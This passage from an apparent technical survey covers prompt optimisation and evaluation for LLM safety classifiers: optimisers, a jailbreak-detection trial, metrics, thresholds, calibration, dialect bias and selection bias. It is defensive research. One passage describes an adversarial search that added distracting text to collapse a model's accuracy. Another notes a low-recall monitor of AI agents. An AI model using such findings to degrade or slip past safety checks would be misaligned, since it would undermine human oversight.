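MIPRO was tested on seven tasks, including answering questions from Wikipedia and predicting heart disease, but not on safety classification. It beat the other optimisers on five of them. Tuning the worked examples alone usually helped more than tuning the instructions alone. The exception was a task in which the answer had to follow different format rules depending on whether it was a person, a date or a place. On that task, the untuned prompt scored 6%. Tuning the examples raised the score to 10.4%, tuning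 the instructions to 14.6%, and tuning both to 23.3%. A safety policy resembles this task more than the others because it also consists mostly of conditional rules, which a handful of examples cannot fully convey.

However, the rules have to be in the prompt from the start. The starting prompt for the heart disease task contained no criteria for a diagnosis, and tuning the instructions did not help. The score was 25.8% with tuning and 26.8% without. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues concluded that their optimisers had limited ability to work out a task's rules without a handwritten prompt. If a team's starting prompt only asks "Is this harassment?", an optimiser of this kind is unlikely to recover the team's policy from the labels.

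### GEPA: explanations and prompts with different strengths

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) returns to learning from mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues changed what information the optimiser model receives and which prompts it revises.

ProTeGi gives the optimiser model the item and the correct label, but the model has to infer why the label is correct. GEPA also gives it the classifier's reasoning, where there is any, and written feedback on the answer. This feedback could be an error message for computer code, or an annotator's note for a safety classifier. A note such as "repeats the insult in order to report it" points to the relevant exception much more directly than the label "harmless". Agrawal and colleagues suggest using human explanations in this way, but annotators would have to write them, which makes labelling slower.

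In each round, GEPA takes one existing prompt, runs it on three labelled items and asks the optimiser model to rewrite it using the results. If the new prompt does better on the same three items, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. A sample of three may be too small for a classifier that is already fairly good. At 89% accuracy, about 70% of such samples would contain no mistakes, so no rewrite could score better on them. A team tuning a safety prompt would probably want larger samples, or samples that include known mistakes.

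To choose which prompt to rewrite next, GEPA records which prompts do best on each validation item. Suppose there are six items. Prompt A is right on items 1 to 4, prompt B on items 1 to 3, and prompt C on items 4 to 6. B and C are both 50% accurate, but GEPA drops B because A is right on the same three items and one more. It keeps C because C is right on two items that A gets wrong. It then chooses between A and C at random, weighting each by the number of items on which it is among the best, so the odds are four to three in favour of A.

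Prompt C might handle quoted insults well but miss threats in slang, while A does the opposite. A method that always rewrites the prompt with the highest average would keep working on A and never build on how C handles quotations. At the end, GEPA still returns the single prompt with the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this method of choosing prompts on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The untuned prompts averaged 48.8. Always rewriting the best prompt raised the average to 54.9 and beam search raised it to 54.0, while GEPA reached 61.3. In the main comparison, which covered six tasks and two models, GEPA also beat MIPROv2:

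| Model | Untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

The tasks were mathematics, answering questions, checking claims, following instructions and keeping personal information from an outside model. None was safety classification. A tuned prompt can also be worse than the one it replaces, which the averages don't show. On a set of competition mathematics problems, MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 27.3 to 20.0.

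GEPA changes only the instructions, so its results appear to contradict the earlier finding that worked examples matter more. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference partly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes. That is plausible, but they did not test GEPA with the older models that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used. Instructions also have a practical advantage, because worked examples make prompts long. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which matters to a service that sends the prompt with every message it checks. GEPA's prompts also transferred fairly well between models. Those tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by nine points.

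GEPA's standard instructions to the optimiser model are to find "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt. This may help a system that answers questions from an encyclopaedia, but in a policy prompt it could lead the optimiser model to add an exception for every unusual conversation it has seen, including those with wrong labels. Extra text can also lower accuracy. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for prompts that lowered the score, it added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a request to solve mathematics problems. The accuracy of GPT-5 Mini fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

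### A trial on jailbreak detection

Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, applied DSPy to a safety task. They drew balanced samples of 50 rows for training and 60 for development from a public set of 6,142 prompts, 666 of which were jailbreaks. The classifier was GPT-4o mini, run through Microsoft's Azure service.

They had meant to tune either the instructions or the worked examples, but Azure's content filter blocked most of the requests because many contained jailbreaks. They ended up tuning only the examples, using a simpler DSPy optimiser that tries random sets of examples and keeps the best. Other teams may have the same problem, because a data set for tuning a safety classifier contains a lot of the material that providers try to block.

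The researchers compared four methods on 50 prompts. SafetyValidator is a short DSPy program that prompts the model to reason before it answers. The voting version runs the model several times and takes the majority verdict.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Blocked by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 72.4% | 100% | 84.0% | 4 |
| SafetyValidator, untuned | 77.7% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 8 |
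| SafetyValidator, tuned examples | 86.4% | 100% | 92.7% | 6 |
| SafetyValidator with voting, untuned | 89.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 2 |

Tuning the examples raised SafetyValidator's F1 from 80.2% to 92.7%, and this comparison best isolates the effect of tuning. The handwritten prompt, which scored 84.0%, is a weaker point of reference because it was a general list of principles for a helpful assistant, with instructions to classify the request and also answer it if it was harmless. The 59% accuracy reported for that prompt must be a mistake, because a classifier that misses no attacks cannot have an accuracy below its precision.

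Voting reached 91.0% without any tuning or labelled data. It needs several calls for each message, whereas tuned examples only add some length to the prompt. The gap between 91.0% and the tuned version's 92.7% is too small to mean much. The tuned version's percentages correspond to 44 answered prompts, on which it caught all 19 jailbreaks and raised 3 false alarms. If it had missed one jailbreak, its F1 would have been 90%. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter helped recall by blocking some of the real jailbreaks, and they describe the gains in this part of their work as minor.

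They also used MIPROv2 to rewrite an instruction for a different task, spotting faulty computer code. F1 rose from 35.4% to 72.6%. The starting prompt was again very basic, asking only whether the code contained errors of this kind.

### Keeping a person in the loop

All these methods can run without anyone reading the prompts they produce. A person who reads them may notice that a new rule contradicts the policy, or that a supposed mistake is really a wrong label. The simplest way to involve people is to have them do the optimiser model's work.

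Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, used labelled mistakes to rewrite prompts for 14 tasks from published social-science studies. GPT-4 labelled 250 texts for each task, using the instructions that the original studies had given their human annotators. It agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time, so the researchers had roughly 50 disagreements to read per task. They then clarified the prompt wherever it seemed to have caused a mistake. In a task about immigration, for example, GPT-4 had counted any political speech that mentioned a foreign country. The researchers revised the prompt so that such a mention counted only if the speech explicitly connected it to American immigration.

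When GPT-4 labelled the same texts again, accuracy and F1 improved in most cases, but usually only slightly. The researchers measured the change on the texts they had just studied, so the improvement on new texts may have been even smaller. ProTeGi's larger gains probably have a lot to do with the starting prompts. Instructions that had already guided human annotators through a study left fewer gaps than a question such as "Is the following text hate speech?" A safety team with a detailed policy can probably expect results closer to those of Pangakis and Wolken.

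Recall fell in more tasks than it rose. The most common mistakes were false positives on texts that used language loosely related to the topic. The natural remedy is to narrow the definition, but each narrower definition risks excluding some texts that belong, as candidate B did in the harassment example.

Pangakis and Wolken recommend stopping after one or two rounds, because further changes may work only for the texts the team has read. They say a team that changes the prompt heavily should also revise the annotators' instructions and label new texts.

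Someone who runs a small video channel is unlikely to spend the time to read 50 disagreements. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool for people who want to filter comments to their own taste. The user describes the filter and labels a few comments, which the tool chooses by classifying each comment five times and looking for inconsistent verdicts. Inconsistency often means that the description is unclear.

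When the filter makes mistakes, a language model explains each one, and the tool groups similar explanations. The user can choose a group to work on or a single mistake that matters to them, and can correct the model's explanation. The tool then proposes changes, which can only add or edit rules about what to catch or what to leave alone. It scores these changes on the labelled comments and shows the best ones to the user, who decides which to accept. A short new rule is much easier to check than a prompt that an optimiser model has entirely rewritten.

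In a lab study, 16 social-media users, recruited through messages to university students, compared Promptimizer with an adapted version of ProTeGi. Each participant chose a topic, political hate speech or food culture, and labelled 200 comments, 100 of which the researchers kept for testing. Each method then revised the same initial filter over three rounds. Every participant preferred Promptimizer for this, although they found it fairly demanding. They also rated its changes easier to understand and thought it had improved their filters more.

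The test scores do not support that last impression. Wang and colleagues report an average F1 of 75.6% for Promptimizer and 74.9% for ProTeGi. These values cannot be right as printed, because the reported precision and recall limit the average F1 to about 67%, so some columns may have the wrong headings. But the two methods differed by at most 1.5 percentage points on all four measures in the table, so they performed about equally well whichever column is F1. The researchers say participants may have judged by a few memorable examples, or favoured the filter they had worked on themselves.

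The test may also not have measured something that the participants noticed. They had labelled the test comments before they began to refine their filters, and at least one of them changed some earlier labels after deciding that the filter shouldn't catch those comments. Shankar and colleagues described this as criteria drift. A filter that followed the participant's new opinion would score lower wherever the test labels still reflected the old one.

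## Choosing the score to optimise and the threshold for flagging

A tuning method keeps the prompt with the best score, so the choice of score affects which mistakes remain, as it did with the harassment policy.

### What each score rewards

Suppose a team has three wordings of a policy: a narrow one that flags few conversations, a medium one, and a broad one that flags many. It tests all three on 40 harmful and 160 harmless conversations. *Balanced accuracy*, in the table below, is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the classifier lets through.

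| Wording | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 26 | 2 | 92.0% | 81.9% | 76.5% |
| Medium | 33 | 10 | 91.5% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Broad | 38 | 24 | 87.0% | 90.0% | 74.5% |

The narrow wording has the highest accuracy because it makes only 16 mistakes. But 14 of those are harmful cases it missed, and accuracy gives a missed case the same weight as a false positive.

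The broad wording scores higher on balanced accuracy, which gives the 40 harmful conversations as much total weight as the 160 harmless ones. One miss therefore lowers the score as much as four false positives. If only one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, one miss would lower it as much as 999 false positives, and a team using this score could block a very large number of harmless conversations without noticing.

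The medium wording has the highest F1. F1 also trades misses against false positives, but at a rate that nobody chose and that changes with the share of harmful examples in the data. It doesn't reflect how serious either kind of mistake is.

Some teams set a maximum false-positive rate and choose the prompt with the highest recall within that limit. A limit of 10% rules out the broad wording, which flags 15% of the harmless conversations, and leaves the medium one as the best choice. With a limit of 5%, only the narrow wording qualifies, even though it misses 35% of the harmful conversations. Once a prompt is within the limit, reducing its false positives further doesn't improve its score.

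A *cost-weighted score* makes the team say how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses this formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the prevalence, the miss rate is 1 minus recall, and λ is the number of false positives that are as bad as one miss. With λ = 10 and a prevalence of 20%, the narrow, medium and broad wordings score 0.71, 0.40 and 0.22, and lower is better, so the broad one is best. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, they score about 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15, and the narrow one is best, even though λ is still 10. The formula treats a missed insult and a missed death threat as equally bad unless the team sets a separate λ for each kind of harm.

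Hu gave six general-purpose open models the same instructions and about 1,400 items from seven public data sets, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. The two models fail in opposite ways, but you can't tell that from their accuracies, 54% and 68%. These models are fairly old, but the newer GPT-5.4 mini also made one kind of error more often than the other, flagging about 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones.

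According to Hu, OLMo has the lowest cost of the six when at most 5% of content is harmful. However, at 5% and with λ = 1, OLMo's cost is 0.12, while flagging nothing would have a cost of 0.05. With λ = 1, the cost is the overall error rate, so it has the same flaw as accuracy. A team should check that its classifier has a lower cost than flagging nothing at its chosen λ.

Small details of the prompt can also change which kind of error a model mainly makes. Hu tested two changes on 12 combinations of four models and three data sets. Rewording the instructions left the main type of error the same in 11 combinations, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four. A tuned prompt may therefore score better partly because of which letter stands for which answer.

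### From yes or no to a threshold

A prompt that returns only 1 or 0 has a single recall and a single false-positive rate, and the team has to edit the prompt to change them. A graded score lets the team choose how suspicious an item must be before the classifier flags it. Teams usually calculate this score from the model's probability for each possible answer. If the next token has a 60% probability of being "unsafe" and a 20% probability of being "safe", the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Some commercial services hide these probabilities.

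To limit the false-positive rate to 1%, a team can score 1,000 harmless items from its validation set and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The classifier then flags 10 of them, provided there are no ties. The rate on new items from the same source could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. With only 160 harmless items, a team could hardly set such a threshold, because two false positives would already put the rate at 1.25%.

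*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives an example from another detection task, finding hidden marks in the output of AI systems. The researchers aimed for a 5% false-positive rate and repeated the calibration on 20 random splits of their data into sets of 200 and 800. The actual rate ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%.

A limit on false positives can be combined with another score. In *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security classifier for language models, the developers chose the thresholds with the highest F1 among those that kept the false-positive rate at or below 1%. They set this limit because operators report that people start to ignore the alarms when the rate is above roughly 1%.

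The reported rates must also come from the rule the classifier will use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes published code that estimated error rates by interpolating linearly between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting verdicts. For one simple classifier, the code gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but the classifier had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%.

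### Reasoning can spoil the score

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that letting classifiers reason before they answered usually raised accuracy but reduced recall when very few false positives were allowed. A Llama model that the researchers had trained for safety classification caught 76.9% of unsafe items when it reasoned first, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to hold the false-positive rate to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning. OpenAI recommends asking gpt-oss-safeguard for a rationale, but these results show that reasoning doesn't help every classifier under a strict false-positive limit.

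The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. In one example, the model first gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, but raised this to 99% as it reasoned. When many safe messages score near 1, a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many of the harmful ones.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model prompted without further training, showed the same pattern. The table gives its recall at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over nine test sets.

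| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence that the model states | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence was worse in both columns, and recall was zero on several data sets. Models tend to output the same few round numbers, so the threshold can't be set precisely. If 40 of 1,000 harmless items have a stated confidence of 95, a threshold of 95 flags all 40, and the next higher threshold may miss nearly all the harmful items.

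Another way to get a graded score is to run the classifier several times and take the share of "harmful" verdicts, but reasoning can make this score uninformative too. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) repeatedly generated a small safety model's reasoning and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so most items would score 0 or 1.

The wording of the prompt affects the score. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one data set, at a false-positive rate of 1%. An edit can shift all the scores, so a threshold that suits the old prompt may be wrong for the new one. A fair comparison requires a separate threshold for each prompt, set on the validation set.

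### Calibrated probabilities

"Calibrated" has two senses. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls a threshold calibrated if it gives the intended error rates. In the other sense, a classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the items it gives a 90% probability of harm should be harmful.

With calibrated probabilities, a team can calculate the threshold directly from λ. If an item has probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 1 − p for flagging it and λp for letting it through. Flagging has the lower expected loss when p is above 1 / (1 + λ), which is about 9% for λ = 10.

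Most language models are too confident for this to work without a correction. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found overconfidence in nine trained safety models, and Hu found it in all six general-purpose ones. The standard correction, *temperature scaling*, converts the probability to log-odds, divides by a number T, and converts back:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1 / T) × log(p / (1 − p))

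Dividing the log-odds by T = 3 turns a probability of 99.9% into about 91%. Hu fitted one T per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot improve a classifier's recall at a given false-positive rate.

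Good calibration is therefore a poor reason to choose one prompt over another. Before correction, OLMo was among the best calibrated of the six models, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. The order of the scores matters more if people will review uncertain cases. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo's was still 24.7%.

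### When harm is rare

Test sets usually contain far more harm than real traffic. Consider the first example prompt, with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%, on a service where one message in 1,000 is harmful. In a million messages, it flags 850 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 99,900 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Precision is 850 / 100,750, or about 0.8%, although it was 68% on the test set. In general:

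precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% raises precision to about 8%. Raising recall to 100% instead would raise precision only to 1%. For half of the flagged messages to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.085%. To measure a rate that low, a team would need nearly 12,000 harmless messages to expect even 10 false positives.

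F1 depends on precision, so the prompt with the highest F1 can also change with prevalence. On the 200 conversations, the medium wording had an F1 of 79.5%, compared with 76.5% for the narrow one. If one message in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the narrow wording would have the higher F1, at about 9% compared with 3%. A team can calculate F1 for its expected prevalence from its measured error rates, without collecting a new test set.

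Probabilities need the same adjustment. Suppose temperature scaling on a data set where half the items are harmful gives an item a 91% chance of being harmful, which is odds of about 10 to 1. On a service where the odds of harm are 1 to 999, the item's odds become 10 to 999, or a chance of about 1%.

One remedy is to run a second classifier on what a first one flags, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. Suppose the first classifier flags 50,000 of a million messages, including 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones, so 1.9% of the messages reaching the second classifier are harmful. With the example prompt, the second classifier would now have a precision of about 14%, and the two together would catch 81% of the harmful messages. The precision estimate is probably optimistic, because the harmless messages that reach the second classifier are those the first one wrongly flagged, and the second may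 wrongly flag more than 10% of them.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that 10 of the 400 harmful items in a test set encourage eating disorders. The old prompt catches all 10 and a new prompt misses all 10. Those misses lower overall recall by only 2.5 percentage points, so if the new prompt also caught 11 more ordinary insults, its overall recall would be higher than the old prompt's. The optimiser would then keep the new prompt even though it misses an entire category of harm.

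A team can set a minimum recall for each category and reject any prompt that falls below it, so that a good overall score doesn't hide poor recall on rare harms. This requires enough examples in each category to measure recall reliably. If a prompt catches 8 of 10 examples, its true recall on that category could reasonably be anywhere between 49% and 94%. The team could instead optimise the average recall across categories, giving each category equal weight. Rare harms then count for more, but a category with 10 examples adds a lot of noise to the score.

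Averages over several data sets can be just as misleading, as the tests of GLiGuard show. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that is trained rather than prompted, but its design involved a choice that also arises when writing a policy prompt. The classifier judges whether a user's prompt is safe and separately predicts categories of harm and types of jailbreak. Zaratiana and colleagues compared using the safety verdict alone with rules that also flag the prompt if another prediction indicates a problem. The table gives F1 on five public data sets.

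| Flag if any of these indicates a problem | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdict | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak type | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

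The extra rules can only add flags, so they can't reduce recall. They helped on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where a high proportion of the prompts are harmful. On the OpenAI data, using all three predictions lowered F1 by about six points, which Zaratiana and colleagues attribute to false positives on borderline prompts. They report only F1 for these comparisons, so we don't know how much recall and precision changed.

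They adopted the second rule because it had the best average, but that average depends on the two data sets with many harmful items. On the other three, the second rule lowers the average from 82.0 to 80.6. Hu warns that a test set with only harmful items rewards a model for flagging everything, and that a set with mostly harmful items does so to a lesser degree.

Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule on the same data sets that they use for their main results, which makes those results too favourable, but only slightly. Using only the safety verdict, GLiGuard would still rank fourth of the seven classifiers they compared on user prompts. On model responses, the two rules they tested both averaged 82.7.

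A policy prompt that says "flag the message if it breaks any of these rules" works similarly. If each of 14 rules wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and their mistakes were independent, the prompt would wrongly flag about 13%. The mistakes probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a new rule should still be kept only if tests on harmless examples show that it wrongly flags few of them.

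### Languages and dialects

Error rates also vary between groups of users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems. The paper's harmless examples resembled hate speech, for instance by quoting an insult to condemn it, and its harmful ones expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. The table gives some results for two trained safety models, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard.

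| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models appear to treat Hindi speakers best if we count only false positives, but they also miss the most hate in Hindi. PolyGuard serves Arabic speakers badly on both false positives and missed hate. Error rates would probably be lower in ordinary moderation, because the examples were deliberately difficult and the developers built both models to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy.

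A separate threshold for each language can help when the model ranks messages well but gives one language higher scores than another. It can't do much for Hindi here, because Qwen3Guard scores a random hateful example above a random harmless one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Moving the threshold would mostly trade missed hateful messages for harmless ones wrongly flagged, or the reverse.

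The gap between the best and worst languages can also come from chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, and each had 100 test examples, the expected gap between the best and worst measured rates would still be 9.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one language's error rate is 10 points higher, a team needs about 200 examples per language for each kind of error. To detect a five-point difference, it needs about 800.

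*TWGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in Taiwan, notes that researchers generally test safety models by language and not by regional variety. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that one widely used trained classifier rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, so a single threshold would flag speakers of African American English more often. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion detection, GPT-based and other models wrongly detected anger in African American English at more than twice the usual rate. Neither of the last two studies tested a policy prompt, but both give a team good reason to measure false positives by dialect.

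The labels can hide differences in false-positive rates between groups. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. If annotators wrongly label harmless messages in a dialect as harmful, the measured false-positive rate for that group can be too low.

### Using the classifier to grade other models

Developers also use safety classifiers to estimate how often another model gives harmful replies. The share that the classifier flags is usually wrong as an estimate, because it leaves out missed harm and includes false positives. If q is the flagged share, r the recall, f the false-positive rate and π the true share of harmful replies, then

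q = rπ + f(1 − π)

The first term is the harmful replies that the classifier catches, and the second is the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same result, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose a classifier with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 13% of a model's replies. The true rate is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 4%. If the false-positive rate is really 12%, the true rate is about 1.4%.

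The estimate depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall, because most replies are harmless. Near the 4% estimate, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in recall changes it by about 0.05. If the 10% false-positive rate came from 16 false positives among 160 harmless conversations, the real rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 16%. At 6%, nearly 9% of the model's replies would be harmful. At 16%, the formula gives a negative number, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the same problem for medical tests.

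A corrected rate should therefore come with an interval that includes the uncertainty in r and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculates one by repeatedly resampling both its data and the classifier's error rates, applying the formula each time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes a way to divide human labelling between the two classes to make the interval narrower. When harm is rare, most of the labelling should go to harmless examples.

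*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when r and f are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked the work of automated transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault, and in one deployment it reported none. The paper concludes that when recall is this low, a flagged share near zero is weak evidence of the true rate.

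The formula also assumes that r and f are the same for the replies being graded as for the labelled examples. This assumption can easily fail when a developer compares two models. If the newer model adds long safety warnings that mention the forbidden subject, the classifier may flag more of its harmless replies, and the developer would mistake the extra flags for an increase in harm.

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids that assumption by using human labels on a random sample of the same model's replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a refined version, here with w for the weight:

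estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (flagged share of all replies − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose people label 500 of the replies and find that 5% are harmful. The classifier flags 14% of those 500 but 13% of the full set, so the sample probably contains slightly too much harm. With w = 1, the estimate is 5% + (13% − 14%), or 4%. The refined version chooses w to reduce random error, so a poor classifier has little influence. With w = 0, the estimate is just the human rate. The method is more general than the correction for yes-or-no verdicts because it also works for averages of graded scores. However, it needs new human labels for each model, whereas a developer using the correction can reuse one labelled set if they trust that r and f stay the same. It also needs a large sample when harm is very rare. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 500 would contain no harmful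 replies about 61% of the time.

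## Why the score of the selected prompt tends to be too high

A prompt's score depends on both how good the prompt is and which items happen to be in the labelled set. A team that scores many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to pick a prompt that is good but also lucky in the items it was scored on, so its score is too high. This error is called *selection bias*, and it occurs even if nobody has rewritten a prompt to fit the examples.

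### The best of twenty equal prompts

Suppose a team tests 20 policy prompts that all have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would be right on 80% of an endless supply of similar conversations. On a set of 100 conversations, most of them will score a little above or below 80%. The *standard error* gives the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy p measured on n items, it is

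standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 100, this is 4 percentage points. About two-thirds of the scores should fall between 76% and 84%.

If the 20 scores are independent, the highest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winning prompt would therefore score about 87.5%, but it would be right only 80% of the time on new conversations. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the winning prompt would score about 82.4%. The table gives the average selection bias, in percentage points, for other numbers of equally good prompts.

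| Prompts compared | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Halving the bias takes four times as many items. Testing more prompts increases it, though slowly.

Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing by score also finds better prompts. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as that of the chance error. The winner would then score about 91% on average and have a true accuracy of about 85%. The team would gain about 5 points over a typical candidate but measure a gain of more than 10.

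### Why sharing the items reduces the bias

The team tests every prompt on the same 100 conversations, so the scores aren't independent, as they would be if the team drew 100 new conversations for each prompt. Some conversations are so easy that every prompt classifies them correctly, and some are so hard that every prompt gets them wrong. An unusually easy set raises every score, but it doesn't help one prompt overtake another, because the ranking depends only on the conversations that the prompts classify differently.

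If any two prompts differ on a share d of the n items, with one right and the other wrong, the part of each prompt's chance error that the others don't share has a standard error of √(d / 2n). Two prompts with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would differ on about 32 of 100 items, which gives the 4 points used above. Slight rewordings of the same policy might differ on only 8, which reduces the standard error to 2 points. The best of 20 equal prompts would then show about 83.7% instead of 87.5%. The whole set could still be easier or harder than average, typically by about 3.5 points, but that could either raise or lower the winner's score.

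### Recall depends on few items

Only the harmful conversations count towards recall. If a set of 200 conversations has 40 harmful ones and a prompt's true recall is 85%, the standard error of its measured recall is about 5.6 points. If 20 such prompts had independent results, the best would have a measured recall of about 95%. The false-positive rate depends on the other 160 conversations, so a true rate of 10% has a standard error of only 2.4 points.

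The team would need about 320 harmful conversations to reduce the standard error of recall to 2 points. That means labelling 1,600 conversations if 20% are harmful, or 32,000 if 1% are. A team that chooses its prompt by recall on a small set therefore runs a high risk of choosing one that scored well by luck.

### Intervals and paired tests

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. A good method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest method takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a prompt that classifies 80 of 100 conversations correctly has an interval from about 72% to 88%. Wilson's method is more reliable for small samples. For a prompt that catches 34 of 40 harmful conversations, it gives an interval for recall from 71% to 93%.

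An interval does not correct for selection bias, because it is centred on the biased score. If the best of the 20 equally accurate prompts scored 88%, the simple interval would run from 82% to 94% and exclude the true accuracy of 80%.

Comparing two prompts by checking whether their intervals overlap can miss a real difference, because it ignores that both prompts classified the same items. *McNemar's test* uses only the items on which one prompt was right and the other wrong. If the two prompts are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that was right on any of these items. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

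In the harassment example, candidate B reduced false positives from 16 to 8 among 160 harmless conversations. It could have fixed 8 mistakes and made no new ones, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)^8, or about 0.008. It could also have fixed 14 and made 6 new ones, which gives p of about 0.12. The two false-positive rates are the same in both cases, so the team needs the individual verdicts to run the test. It should also test harmful and harmless conversations separately, so that a gain on one doesn't hide a loss on the other. If fewer than six verdicts changed, the p-value cannot be below 0.05, even if every change was an improvement.

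Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, applied this test to a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents, a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, that judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A fixed rule combined their votes. Ji rewrote their prompts with a method inspired by GEPA, producing seven alternative panels. The best, which changed the sceptic's prompt, raised accuracy on 120 held-out examples from 53.3% to 59.2%. It corrected seven of the original panel's errors and introduced no new ones, so p = 2 × (1/2)^7, or 0.016.

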